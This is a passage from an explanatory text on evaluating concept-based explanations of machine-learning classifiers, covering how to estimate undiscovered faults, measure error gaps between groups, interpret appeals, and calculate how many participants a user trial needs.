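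- *Error gaps* are the differences between groups of people in missed cases and false alarms.

The first measure covers only the faults that somebody has found. To estimate how many remain, a company could have two teams search independently. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16 different faults, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy faults.

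After a concept is deleted, the same fault can reappear through a different concept, as when "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" in Enouen and Galhotra's cat and dog classifier. The company should therefore keep the images that exposed a fault and test every new version of the model on them, instead of checking only whether the deleted concept has come back.

The number of successful appeals is hard to interpret because it rises when explanations improve, but also when the model makes more mistakes. Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If they find that 100 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, and appeals overturned 20 of those 100, then appeals corrected a fifth of the mistakes.

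Error gaps are difficult to measure because organizations often learn the truth about only some people. A bank sees whether a borrower repays but not whether a rejected applicant would have, and a hospital usually has biopsy results only for lesions that looked suspicious. Following up a random sample of the other patients would help. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold.

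An organization that introduces concept explanations everywhere on the same day cannot distinguish their effect from that of other changes. It could instead randomly choose which clinics or branches start first and compare them with those that have not yet started.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the four-point difference in the sparrow task, between 83 percent with interactive concepts and 79 percent with only the label, is the true one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

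n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With p₁ = 0.83 and p₂ = 0.79, the part in square brackets is 0.141 + 0.166 = 0.307, and n is 7.84 × 0.307 / 0.0016, or about 1,500.

Judgments by the same person are correlated, because a careful person tends to get most of them right. This multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 2,860 judgments, or 286 people. A correlation of 0.2 would raise this to about 420 people, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

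Bogani and colleagues had about 86 people per group. They had chosen a minimum of 85 for an 82 percent chance of detecting a different effect, a small interaction between the type of support, the correct label and whether the model was right. Under the assumptions above, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true four-point advantage over the label alone, and correcting for several comparisons reduced that chance further. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that interactive concepts do not help.

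Having each person make more judgments reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. With 50 judgments each, a group still needs about 180 people, and at this correlation no number of judgments would bring it below about 150. The trial would need fewer doctors if each one judged some cases with concepts and others without, in random order, because differences in how careful the doctors are would then affect both conditions equally. With ten cases of each kind and the same assumptions, about 136 doctors would be enough for the whole trial. But a doctor who has learned from the explanations to look for streaks may keep looking for them without help, which would hide part of the benefit.

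A fairness trial that compares two equally large groups of patients needs roughly 6,000 independent judgments per version of the model to detect a four-point change in the accuracy gap between them. That is about four times as many as it takes to detect a four-point change in overall accuracy. If the trial measures the gap in missed melanomas, only judgments about patients who have melanoma count toward the 6,000.
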